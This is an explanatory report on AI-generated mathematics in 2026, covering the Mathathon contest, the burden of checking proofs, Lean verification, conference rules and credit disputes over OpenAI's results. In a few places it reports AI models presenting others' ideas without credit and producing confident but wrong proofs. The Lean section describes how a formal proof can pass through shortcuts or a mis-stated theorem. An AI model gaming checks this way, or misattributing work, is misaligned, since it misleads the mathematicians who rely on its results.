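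SAIR already had a program of competitions that the Mathathon could join. Through them, it offers the public open data, benchmarks, tools and models for work on AI and science. The first was a "Mathematics Distillation Challenge". SAIR also organizes Caltech's *Science x AI Summit 2026*, a day of talks and panels for scientists, AI builders, industry and investors, with the university's Merkin Center for Pure and Applied Mathematics. The students may have found their new partner through this connection, though the summit and the contest are separate events.

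SAIR was not among the supporters listed on the contest's website on September 1, so it probably joined between then and the podcast episode. It may have joined to rescue the event after OpenAI left, or the organizers may have been negotiating with it before the letter appeared.

A partnership with a science foundation could have answered some of the critics' concerns. A student who enters a contest run with Tao's foundation is harder to accuse of providing free advertising for an AI company. SAIR might also have been able to recruit specialists to check the proofs, which would have been much harder for a group of undergraduates. But these benefits depend on the terms. If Anthropic was still supplying most of the credits, the contest remained closely tied to an AI company despite its new name. Anyone who thought that producing mathematics quickly with AI adds no value also had little reason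 to welcome a partner whose stated purpose is to accelerate discovery. Tao's role at SAIR does not show that he personally approved the contest.

### Whether the contest took place

It is unclear whether the organizers held the round planned for October 30 to November 1, how many teams took part, or what they produced.

The organizers probably did not give up in September. On September 11, after OpenAI's exit, McKay still described the contest as an upcoming event with a first round on October 30. The SAIR partnership suggests that someone continued to work on it. But a competition page can stay online after organizers postpone or cancel an event, so the link in Learning Curve's notes does not establish that any team competed.

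The format may also have changed. The original plan was to bring a hundred selected teams to Caltech, whereas SAIR's competitions make problems and tools available to a wider community. The organizers could have kept the weekend on campus and used SAIR's website only to publicize it, or moved some or all of the contest online. An online contest might have reached more people, but the oral defenses would have been harder to run because examiners could not easily have told whether contestants were reading answers from a model.

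It is too early to judge the mathematics. Even if the first round went ahead on schedule, the teams that advanced would still be in their six months of further research, and specialists might still be checking the proofs.

On October 6, more than three weeks before the planned round, OpenAI released manuscripts on many well-known problems. A team that had chosen one of these problems in September would have had to find another, or try to explain or improve an existing proof. The critics had warned that Mathathon teams might solve problems before the mathematicians who were already working on them, and OpenAI, the contest's former sponsor, could have done the same to the teams.

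### The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence

Eleven days after Roberts wrote that OpenAI wanted to engage more with mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) announced its creation in a guest post on Tao's blog. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research center in Princeton, New Jersey, hosts the group.

It has nine members: François Charles of the École normale supérieure in Paris, Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, Timothy Gowers of the Collège de France and Cambridge, Martin Hairer of EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Ulrike Tillmann of Oxford, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, and Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard. Gowers, Hairer and Witten have won the Fields Medal. Gowers and Wood had commented publicly on OpenAI's unit-distance proof in May.

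According to the website of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, OpenAI originally approached some of the group's future members about setting up an external advisory board for the company. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent group and invited the others to join. The members accept no payment, offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to matter for mathematics, and promise to publish their recommendations. Wood told The Harvard Crimson that the goal was to work "for the best interests of mathematics" (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

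*Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) traces the group to OpenAI's response to the Fields medallists' declaration, which was about AI companies and mathematics in general. Hairer had signed the declaration, and nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by September 22. The group was not a direct result of the Mathathon letter and did not take on the student contest. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the large number of results that the company said its internal model had produced.

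Hairer gave several reasons for joining. He thought the companies had been publishing important results with "abject levels of scholarship", and that mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better would be in a weak position to complain. He also thought that refusing to talk would let OpenAI portray them as out-of-touch luddites. The declaration had called on the companies to help fix the problems urgently, so he felt it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to start talking to them.

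He acknowledged that nine people can't represent a profession with strong and conflicting opinions, and that AI companies may ignore their advice or use it for publicity. The group is even less representative because its members are all senior, and the Mathathon's critics were especially worried about students and mathematicians early in their careers.

The mathematician Jérôme Buzzi raised a different objection in a comment on Hairer's post. He argued that if the companies had been interested in academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians to help meet them. On this view, OpenAI did not lack advice, and the group's members would do better to help mathematicians organize themselves. Hairer's case is easier to defend if some of the companies' failings came from ignorance or haste. It still has some merit if the companies knew the standards and ignored them, because outsiders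 can compare the companies' conduct with the published advice.

The first chance for such a comparison came on October 6, when OpenAI released its manuscripts. The next day, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics accused the company of ignoring the central premise of the group's advice. The association said it had opened its first advisory statement by saying that companies developing the most advanced AI should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. It also complained that OpenAI had claimed legitimacy from the group, which is close to the misuse Hairer had feared.

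The release alone does not prove that OpenAI disregarded this advice. The company's model had already resolved more than 100 problems by the day the group announced itself, and publishing existing results differs from producing more. Whether OpenAI kept testing new problems on internal models after receiving the advice would be clearer evidence.

The group's first recommendation is good evidence of its independence, since an advisory board that OpenAI controlled would be unlikely to begin by objecting to the research it had been asked to help publish. But the group cannot enforce its recommendations, and its members say on their website that each company remains responsible for its own decisions.

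## Slop mathematics and the unpaid work of checking proofs

Someone has to check a proof before mathematicians can rely on it. The Mathathon's critics called what the teams would produce "slop mathematics", and they expected the teams to leave most of the checking to people outside the contest.

### What the term means

The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* uses the phrase "slop mathematics" once, at the start of its first concern, and does not define it. The sentences that follow suggest that it means results that an AI model generated in a hurry, that the people releasing them have not carefully verified, and that other mathematicians therefore have to check. 凤凰网 used the term more loosely, for AI companies' habit of announcing that a model has solved an open problem and leaving researchers to supply the proof and the applications. The letter accuses the companies of something similar in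 a different part, but does not call it slop.

As the critics use the word, a result can be slop and still be true. For example, a team might post an AI-written proof that none of its members had read, and the proof might happen to be correct. If a mathematician checks an argument for months and still publishes a false proof, that is an ordinary mistake rather than slop.

A correct proof can also be unreadable. When OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in October, a senior colleague of Melissa Lee of Monash University tried to read the one about a favorite problem. Lee said he found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have sent it "straight into the bin" (quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). The proof may well be right, but someone will have to rewrite it before others can use it.

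Other results are correct and readable but unimportant. In *Where will all the papers go?* (2026), David Craven, a professor at the University of Birmingham, estimates that he could produce two AI-written papers a day on minor but useful questions in his field, and read both carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. Those papers would not be slop, because he would have checked them.

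Each of these defects needs a different remedy. Lean can rule out a false proof, but it doesn't make a proof readable, and checking doesn't make a minor result important. People with the time and expertise can avoid producing slop just by checking a result before they release it.

### Testing the critics' argument

The critics argued that teams would produce results quickly, that the undergraduates on those teams might lack the expertise to verify them, and that the rules did not require anyone to post a paper on arXiv. They concluded that the mathematical community would have to check the results without pay or credit.

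They were right about the speed, which was the point of a 40-hour contest. Craven reports that commercial models became useful for mathematics around June 2026, and that by September he could press a button and receive a respectable 20-page paper on a minor problem. But speed burdens other people only if teams release their results quickly. The delayed second prize gave teams still in the running some reason to hold back their results, since an error could cost them the money, but it gave the other teams no reason to wait.

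The critics were sensible to write only that undergraduates "may" lack expertise, since Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, had already used AI to solve one of Erdős's problems by February (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). The oral defense would have caught some of the teams that lacked expertise, but the examiners would have had little time to read the proofs first. If the teams' problems ranged over many fields, most examiners would also have been judging work outside their specialty.

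The front page of Caltech Mathathon mentioned no payment for the people who would verify the results, which supports the critics on unpaid checking. Journal referees generally work without pay too, but Craven explains that mathematicians referee other people's papers because they want someone to referee theirs. AI models add papers without adding referees, so this exchange breaks down.

The organizers could have restored some of that exchange by having each team check another team's proof before the second round. Students would have missed errors that specialists catch, but they might have removed the worst arguments before any specialist had to read them.

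The complaint about credit is only partly right, because people who explain or improve a famous proof can publish that work. The nine mathematicians who checked OpenAI's unit-distance proof published a simplified version under their own names, and Philip Engel's paper on the six-sphere is now a standard reference for a result first announced in Claude's manuscript. But someone who spends a week finding the gap in an obscure proof usually gets nothing to put on a job application.

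Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects the idea that the extra work is a fault. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that interpreting an AI system's output may take a community of mathematicians, as some human work does. His examples include the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans thousands of pages and decades of papers. Nguyen was answering the Fields medallists, but his argument also applies here. It is a good reason to think that interpreting AI proofs can be worthwhile, though it doesn't answer the critics' question about who should pay for the work when a company or a contest chooses to create it.

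### Whether an unposted result needs checking

The missing arXiv rule does not clearly support the argument. If a team kept its proof private, no mathematician outside the contest would have had to check it. Requiring every team to post its results would have made up to a hundred more papers public, and so might have increased the work that the critics wanted to prevent.

Posting a paper doesn't oblige anyone to read it either. Mathematicians check a proof because they have agreed to, as referees do, or because their own work depends on whether it is right. A doctoral student who has spent two years on a conjecture, for example, can't ignore a paper that claims to prove it.

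The objection makes most sense for results that a team announces without publishing the proof. Suppose a team wins a prize on Sunday, a sponsor publicizes the win, and no paper appears. The doctoral student has to decide whether to abandon the problem without a proof to read. The team should bear the burden here, and others would be entitled to treat the problem as open until they see an argument. In practice a student might find that hard, especially if a thesis adviser or a journal editor has heard that the problem is solved.

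So the critics had a good case for a narrower rule that would require a team to post its proof when it announces a result, but let it keep drafts of unannounced results private.

### How many hours a hundred results would take

The burden, in total hours, is the number of results that need checking multiplied by the number of experts who read each one and the hours each reading takes.

Craven's estimate of the reading time is low. Two papers in an eight-hour day is four hours each, including the time to generate them, and these are minor results in the reader's own field. For a claim to have solved a well-known problem, a more realistic assumption is two independent readers working three days each. Even that may be too low, given that the six-sphere went more than five weeks without an independent proof.

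| Assumptions | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| 100 minor results, one reader, 4 hours each | 400 |
| 100 serious claims, two readers, 24 hours each | 4,800 |
| 20 serious claims left after the defenses, two readers, 24 hours each | 960 |

The largest total is nearly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. It probably overstates the burden, because many teams would have solved nothing and a reader can stop at the first fatal error. The smallest total for serious claims assumes that the defenses filter out the other 80 teams and that those teams don't post their proofs anyway. The defenses would add about 100 hours if three examiners spent 20 minutes with each team.

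At $100 an hour, 4,800 hours would cost $480,000, about a quarter of the AI credits' $2 million list price. With the filter, the readings and defenses would cost about $106,000, or 5% of that price. The organizers could therefore have answered much of the complaint about unpaid labor with a fairly small fund, but they would have needed cash because they could not pay referees in credits.

The contest would also have added relatively few papers. Craven reports that mathematics papers on arXiv rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August, so a hundred more would have been under 2% of the August total. The burden could still have been heavy in a particular specialty if ten teams had chosen problems that only a handful of people in the world can judge.

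### First Proof and the October release

The first round of First Proof, in February 2026, is the clearest example of what the critics feared. Eleven mathematicians published ten problems on February 5 and revealed the solutions on February 14. The problems were lemmas, minor theorems of the kind a researcher might give a talented graduate student. Howlett reports that when the First Proof team tried the problems on AI models, the models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct.

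One of those two was less impressive than it looked, because a nearly identical proof already existed. The models failed on another problem even though a sketch of its proof had been available in an archived copy of Martin Hairer's website.

Outsiders sent in their own attempts, and Howlett described most of them as "very convincing nonsense". Such submissions take the most work to check, because an expert has to read well into them before finding the mistake. OpenAI ran an internal model with feedback from human experts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six of the ten answers had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians had already pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. Six days later OpenAI acknowledged, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

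Models improved quickly after that. In the June round they together solved most of the problems, but thirty mathematicians still had to meet to work out which answers were correct.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript, along with a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three concerned Weil classes, objects in algebraic geometry, on certain eight-dimensional spaces.

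Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, far below the eight wrong proofs out of ten in February. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the First Proof team graded every answer, whereas the 0.4% counts only errors that were found within a day and is therefore a minimum.

The withdrawals also show how a mistake spreads when a model writes papers that build on each other. Someone could have checked every new step in either of the two dependent manuscripts and found nothing wrong, because the error was in the paper they relied on. A specialist who wants to check only the result in their own field may therefore have to check several other manuscripts first.

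OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results. If each of the 372 problems had one main result, about 216 were left for people to check by reading. If two people each spent three days on every proof, the checking would take more than 10,000 hours, over twice the highest estimate for the Mathathon. OpenAI may have checked many of these proofs carefully before releasing them, in which case they were not slop. But a sign error came to light within a day, and a careful reader might have caught it beforehand.

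### What a Lean check settles

Lean catches mistakes such as a sign error that breaks an argument. If a complete Lean proof passes, mathematicians don't need to read the argument to know that it is valid, even if it runs to millions of lines. For the ten results that OpenAI released in August, the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean, so the translation need not take people much time.

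A reader still has to check that nobody took a shortcut. An author can leave a "sorry", add an assumption as an axiom, or use a command called native_decide, which relies on the compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions) for part of the checking, so the reader has to trust the compiler too. Software can check for these shortcuts in seconds. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the company noze examined the August files and found none of them in the ten main files, which use only Lean's three standard axioms.

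It is harder to tell whether the theorem in the code is the one in the announcement. For example, Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another, so 1 divided by 2 is 0. Suppose the conjecture is that some proportion is always at least $1/n$. If the programmer accidentally uses natural-number division, the formal statement is only that the proportion is at least 0 whenever $n$ is 2 or more. That is trivially true, and Lean will accept a short proof of it without warning.

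This kind of mismatch became a practical problem in the fall. The website Left to Solve listed 45,232 open problems and invited people to point their AI agents at them, and by December 1 news coverage reported that 2,616 had been solved. The blog Number 10, which is openly hostile to such projects, reported in *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) that thousands of machine-accepted submissions still needed human judgment, and that many had already been found to address the wrong question. It does not say how many, but such errors are to be expected when people can submit proofs in bulk and nobody has carefully checked the formal statements beforehand.

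Contest organizers could avoid most of this by checking the statements first. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems works this way. People review each new problem before it enters the benchmark, and then a program called comparator verifies every solution automatically. If experts spent five hours on each of 20 problems, they would need 100 hours in total, however many teams took part.

Accepting only solutions that a computer can check would have narrowed the contest. Lean's leaderboard favors problems that people can state mostly with definitions already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and many research topics need definitions that nobody has written yet. Epoch AI also selects unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. *FrontierMath* says that its pilot set leans towards combinatorics and number theory because Epoch AI found the most suitable problems there. Under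 such a restriction, the Mathathon's organizers would have had to give up their hope that teams would build new theories.

A Lean check also leaves out much of what the critics meant by verification. They wrote that mathematicians have to "disseminate" results as well as verify them. Someone still has to find out whether the proof is new, as the First Proof team did when it found the earlier proof, and to work out which idea made the proof succeed and explain it to others.

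In *ProofForum* (2026), Marco Trombetti, a professor at the University of Naples, proposes a website where mathematicians can openly discuss, correct and attribute AI-generated results, and eventually validate them. If the site records who found each error, it could give checkers some of the credit that the critics said they lacked, but it would not give them more time.

AI models may be able to reduce the work of checking proofs. Uriel Feige, a theoretical computer scientist, thinks that AI tools can make reviewing both faster and better (*A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, 2026). Epoch AI is more cautious and does not rely on AI to judge advanced proofs written in ordinary language, though that caution may soon be outdated.

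The 2026 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, took a middle course by letting authors request a report from a tool built on Google's Gemini that checks mathematical rigor. The committee choosing the papers did not see the reports. Used this way, a tool helps authors find their mistakes before other people have to.

### Rules that require an explanation

STOC went much further for its 2027 edition. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its program committee says that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The Mathathon's critics had a similar fear about undergraduates, but the committee was worried about submissions to its own conference. It decided to let authors and reviewers use AI, and to change what authors must do in return.

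The conference's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions. Authors must be named humans who take responsibility for the work, and must submit the paper to arXiv before the deadline. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the result and how it differs from earlier work.

The *Author Video Instructions* require an author to present the video in person and be visible on screen, which makes it hard to fake. Authors may not use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the mathematics.

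This shifts more of the work to the person who submits the paper. An author who understands the proof can record a talk in an afternoon, while one who doesn't has to learn the material or risk rejection. A suspicious reviewer may need only a few minutes of the recording to tell whether the author understands the proof. The test is weaker than the Mathathon's oral defense in one respect, because an author can rehearse a script and nobody asks follow-up questions.

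Submissions roughly doubled despite the rules. The two previous conferences had each received about 800, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new policies. The public list of STOC submissions shows 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 committee members before any paper gets a second reader, although outside reviewers share the load. The total might have been higher without the limit of five papers per author, but that limit does little about growth from more people submitting one or two papers each.

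The organizers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, responded to that kind of growth by limiting how many papers each author can submit. For 2027, most authors may submit up to 20, but people who have never published at a major conference in the field may submit only one. Many of the Mathathon's undergraduates would likewise have been new to publishing in mathematics. Limiting each team to one announced result, posted on arXiv before the defense, would have let the students compete and given the examiners something to read before they asked questions.

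## Whether the AI companies committed research misconduct

The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* complains that AI companies bypass peer review and leave mathematicians to check results without pay. The next sentence is its gravest charge: "To put it bluntly, AI companies are engaging in research misconduct." The words "research misconduct" link to a magazine article about the use of earlier mathematicians' ideas without citation, a different fault that the letter itself never mentions.

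The US federal definition of research misconduct weakens the charge, because it doesn't cover bypassing peer review or relying on unpaid checkers. It can cover using someone's ideas without credit, but only if the person responsible was at least reckless, and nobody has publicly shown that about anyone at OpenAI. However, the company did fall short of mathematicians' own standards for giving credit more than once.

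### The federal definition

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of mathematics. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) defines misconduct in NSF-funded research as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication means making up data or results. Falsification means manipulating research materials, or changing or omitting results, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism means taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words "without giving appropriate credit".

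In December 2025, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) extended the definition of research misconduct to people who do any of these things through AI tools. A researcher with an NSF grant can therefore still be charged with plagiarism if a model did the copying.

The Office of Research Integrity (2025), which oversees research that the US health agencies support, has a more detailed rule. It applies to allegations that institutions receive from January 1, 2026 onward, and it excludes "authorship or credit disputes" from plagiarism. Its example is a dispute among former collaborators on a joint project. If the exclusion covered every complaint about missing credit, the ban on taking other people's ideas would mean very little, so the exclusion probably doesn't protect someone who takes an argument from a stranger's published paper.

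The health rule also sets strict conditions for a finding of misconduct. According to eCFR's *Title 42*, the conduct must depart significantly from accepted practice in the field, and the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Honest errors are not misconduct. The evidence must also show that the allegation is more likely true than not.

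Neither rule is likely to apply to OpenAI's proofs. The health rule can cover an industrial laboratory that seeks or receives public health funding, but only for biomedical or behavioral research. There is no sign that NSF funded any of the proofs. The federal definition is still a useful standard because many American researchers will take "research misconduct" to mean what it describes.

### What mathematicians expect of one another

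The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines are much more demanding than the federal rules. Knowingly presenting someone else's discovery as one's own is plagiarism under the guidelines, much as it is under the federal rules. But under the guidelines, mathematicians should also know the work related to their own research, publish the details of an announced result without unreasonable delay, and avoid language that detracts from other people's work. They should give credit even for unpublished and announced results, because knowing that a statement is true is valuable, however one found out.

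The European Mathematical Society's code of practice also states that mathematicians should not publicly claim to have solved a problem unless they can provide full details in good time. Neither society can punish a technology company for ignoring its advice, and neither text forbids working on a problem that someone else is close to solving.

Someone who overlooks a relevant paper falls short of the American guidelines, but this is misconduct under the federal definition only if the oversight was at least reckless.

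### The article behind the accusation

Scientific American published the linked article in the first week of August, a few days after OpenAI released its ten results. It describes complaints about two of them.

One OpenAI result improves the best estimate of how tightly equal balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as the company's own. Miller called the company's treatment of earlier work deliberate and "completely systematic", and said it "points to research misconduct".

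On the other result, the non-sofic group, Francesco Fournier-Facio objected mainly to the press release and its claim that there had been no progress for a decade. He thought that in the paper itself OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier ideas, and he blamed a "big PR machine" that didn't care about being fully accurate.

Miller is the only person in the article who makes the misconduct charge, although the headline refers to "experts". As an author of the 2016 argument, he was well placed to recognize it, but less well placed to know what OpenAI's staff had intended. The article gives no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of his paper and decided to leave it out.

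A spokesperson replied that OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The company planned small updates to the paper that week. The spokesperson didn't answer Miller's charge that the omission was deliberate, but accepted a standard by which others could judge the company.

By that standard, a missing citation in a new preprint is common and usually forgivable. Fournier-Facio's own note on non-sofic groups lacked some citations until correspondents pointed them out. How hard the authors looked beforehand and how quickly they made corrections matter more. OpenAI withdrew the claim about the lost decade within two days. But specialists found both problems within days, so OpenAI could probably have found them by sending each paper to one or two experts before release, as it had done with the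 unit-distance proof in May.

### Whether a model's omission can be plagiarism

In May, Melanie Matchett Wood noticed that the unit-distance paper left out closely related work. She told Scientific American that if a human had known that work and not credited it, the omission would have been "professional malpractice" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

A model can reproduce an argument from its training text even if nobody at the company has read the source. If nobody at OpenAI knew of Miller's 2016 paper, then nobody took its argument knowingly, and the charge of plagiarism depends on whether OpenAI was reckless.

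Wood's remark counts against OpenAI here. From May onward the company had good reason to know that its models could present other people's ideas as new. If it then published ten more papers without an adequate search for earlier work, it took a known risk. But Fournier-Facio praised the attributions in the soficity paper, which suggests that the staff weren't indifferent to the risk, at least for that result. The August evidence supports a finding of carelessness better than one of misconduct.

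The problem continued after the letter. On October 26, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts examined it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on.

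This is stronger evidence than Miller's complaint. The committee did not dispute the mathematics, and it reached its view after studying the proof. Nearly three months after the dispute over the ten results, it also found the fault in a result on one of the most famous problems in mathematical physics, where OpenAI had every reason to take care. The committee did not accuse anyone of misconduct, but each new case makes it harder for OpenAI to describe missing credit as an oversight.

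The 25 Fields medallists had chosen their words more cautiously than the Mathathon's critics. Wallstreetcn's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助* reports that their declaration said companies often release solutions too hastily to cite related work, and that this raises serious problems of attribution and plagiarism. The evidence available in September supported that wording well.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

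The most bitter dispute over credit concerned the Navier–Stokes equations. For a fluid of constant density they are

$$\partial_t u+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out motion) and $f$ an outside force. Setting $\nu=0$ gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. A solution "blows up" if it starts smooth but the fluid's speed grows without bound in a finite time.

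The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether this can happen in three dimensions. Its official text lists four statements, and proving any one of them would be enough. Two are that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in unlimited space (A) and in a space that repeats periodically (B). The other two are that a flow can break down even if the outside force is smooth, again in unlimited space (C) and in periodic space (D).

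The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years using outside forces to create blow-ups in related equations. Their forces were rough, but statements C and D require smooth ones. Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge set out to create a blow-up with smooth forces, using several LLMs, including Anthropic's Claude and the models in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Buckmaster said the collaboration was personal and involved neither employer. They obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations on August 15, and the proof passed Lean's checks a week later. They then began writing a human-readable version.

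OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how it reached its proof. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumor that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and decided to try a new internal model on all the problems still open. They gave different groups of agents (copies of the model that work with tools and exchange messages) different versions of each problem, including all four Clay statements for Navier–Stokes. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to carry useful ideas from one group to another. On September 5, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof of statements C and D. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

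OpenAI executives told reporters that the solution had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes alone. At $25 per million tokens, that output would cost $3.25 million. It is more than one and a half times what all hundred Mathathon teams together could have bought with their credits.

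### The weekend talks

Buckmaster says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on Thursday, September 3, because of a rumor that Anthropic had solved a major problem. He said that he and Alpöge were working privately and would post their results soon, but didn't name the problem. The mathematician replied the same day, offering computing power and asking for details so that OpenAI could avoid competing with them.

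OpenAI already had its proof when Buckmaster spoke to the company that Sunday. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, sent Alpöge a message that is now public. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he said that a model had found the proof "with very little human input" and that the academic honors belonged to Alpöge and Buckmaster.

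The two sides disagree about what followed. Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two offers. In the first, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result, and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. In the second, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting OpenAI's proof. He says Bubeck twice asked to remove Alpöge as an author. Bubeck replies that he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says he was talking about a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to co-author it.

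Both accounts agree that OpenAI wanted Buckmaster, but not Alpöge, as an author on a paper about its own proof. If the pair's work merited authorship, Alpöge had earned it as much as Buckmaster. If it didn't, OpenAI was offering Buckmaster credit for a theorem he had not proved, although he would have earned some credit for rewriting the proof. Bubeck had a commercial reason to treat the two men differently, but no good scholarly reason.

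Buckmaster declined both offers and said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as it proposed. Bubeck then asked him why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat, and says that when he challenged it, Bubeck answered that he didn't have to be nice. Bubeck later apologized for an "extremely poor choice of words". He says he made the remark after Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he retracted it at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Bubeck. No independent body has examined either account.

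Even if Buckmaster's version is accurate, none of this is research misconduct under the federal definition. The health rule excludes authorship disputes, and threatening a colleague is wrong but isn't research misconduct. The phrase "very little human input" is more relevant, because a false account of how someone obtained a result could be falsification. Buckmaster says he learned during the calls that a whole team had steered the work. But OpenAI's published account describes that steering in some detail, and Bubeck says the team didn't know enough fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. The private message was misleading, but it was publicly corrected within two days.

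### The suspicion about Codex

The pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. When Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had seen those sessions, he was told it did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he says, got no answer.

The drafts could have reached the agents in two ways. A person or an agent could have looked them up during the effort, or OpenAI could have trained the model beforehand on text from the sessions. In its September 8 announcement, OpenAI denied the first, writing that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It called the second "unlikely" but said it "cannot rule out" that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had "helped improve our models".

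De-identifying data removes names and other personal details but leaves mathematical ideas intact, so it would protect the pair's privacy but not their claim to have had the idea first.

The next evening, OpenAI gave The New York Times a much firmer statement, which Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reproduces. OpenAI said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system "in any way, including training". Two months before September 9 is early July, so the denial covers the breakthrough of August 15 and everything after it, but not Buckmaster's earlier sessions or any of Alpöge's. Both statements can be true, because the first concerned all of the pair's past use of OpenAI's products.

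Other OpenAI staff supported the denial. According to The Next Web, chief research officer Mark Chen told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem. The researcher Noam Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live access to the web. Brown also acknowledged that the company's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations.

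Buckmaster first wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he wasn't accusing anyone. In later remarks reported by Wallstreetcn, he still said there was no evidence that it had, but argued that the methods in OpenAI's proof and the timing strongly suggested it.

The model's full Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, although Bubeck said at a press briefing that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. Buckmaster thought a model would be unlikely to choose the route through a smooth outside force within days of receiving the problem, since he knew of almost nobody else taking that route.

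A simpler explanation, however, is that the Clay Institute's text includes the forced versions, and OpenAI says it assigned all four statements to its agents. Some groups would have tried the forced route even if nobody had heard of Buckmaster. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, where they could have found the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Two teams that start from the same published papers may well produce similar proofs.

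On the public evidence, it is more likely than not that OpenAI did not take the proof from the Codex sessions. If it had done so knowingly, this would be the clearest case of plagiarism in the controversy, and the American Mathematical Society's duty to credit unpublished work would also apply. Unintended leakage through training would be harder to classify, because ideas from one mathematician's draft would have ended up in another's proof without anyone deciding to take them.

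An investigator could settle much of this. The Next Web lists what is missing: which products and plans the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and the agents' logs. In a federal case, refusing to hand over such records while claiming to have them is evidence of misconduct. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts, but no outside body has the power to demand the logs.

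Whatever happened to the drafts, OpenAI's announcement did not mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, two Spanish mathematicians whose work was public. They developed the approach that the agents used, and Buckmaster gives them the main intellectual credit for it. OpenAI did trace the problem's history back to the nineteenth century and congratulate Buckmaster and Alpöge on their Euler result. An announcement doesn't need a research paper's full bibliography, but it is what most people read, and OpenAI could easily have added two names.

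### Scooping and early announcements

The critics wrote that mathematicians "take care not to scoop other mathematicians at the last mile". Neither federal rules nor the two societies' codes forbid scooping. Avoiding it is a custom that people observe unevenly.

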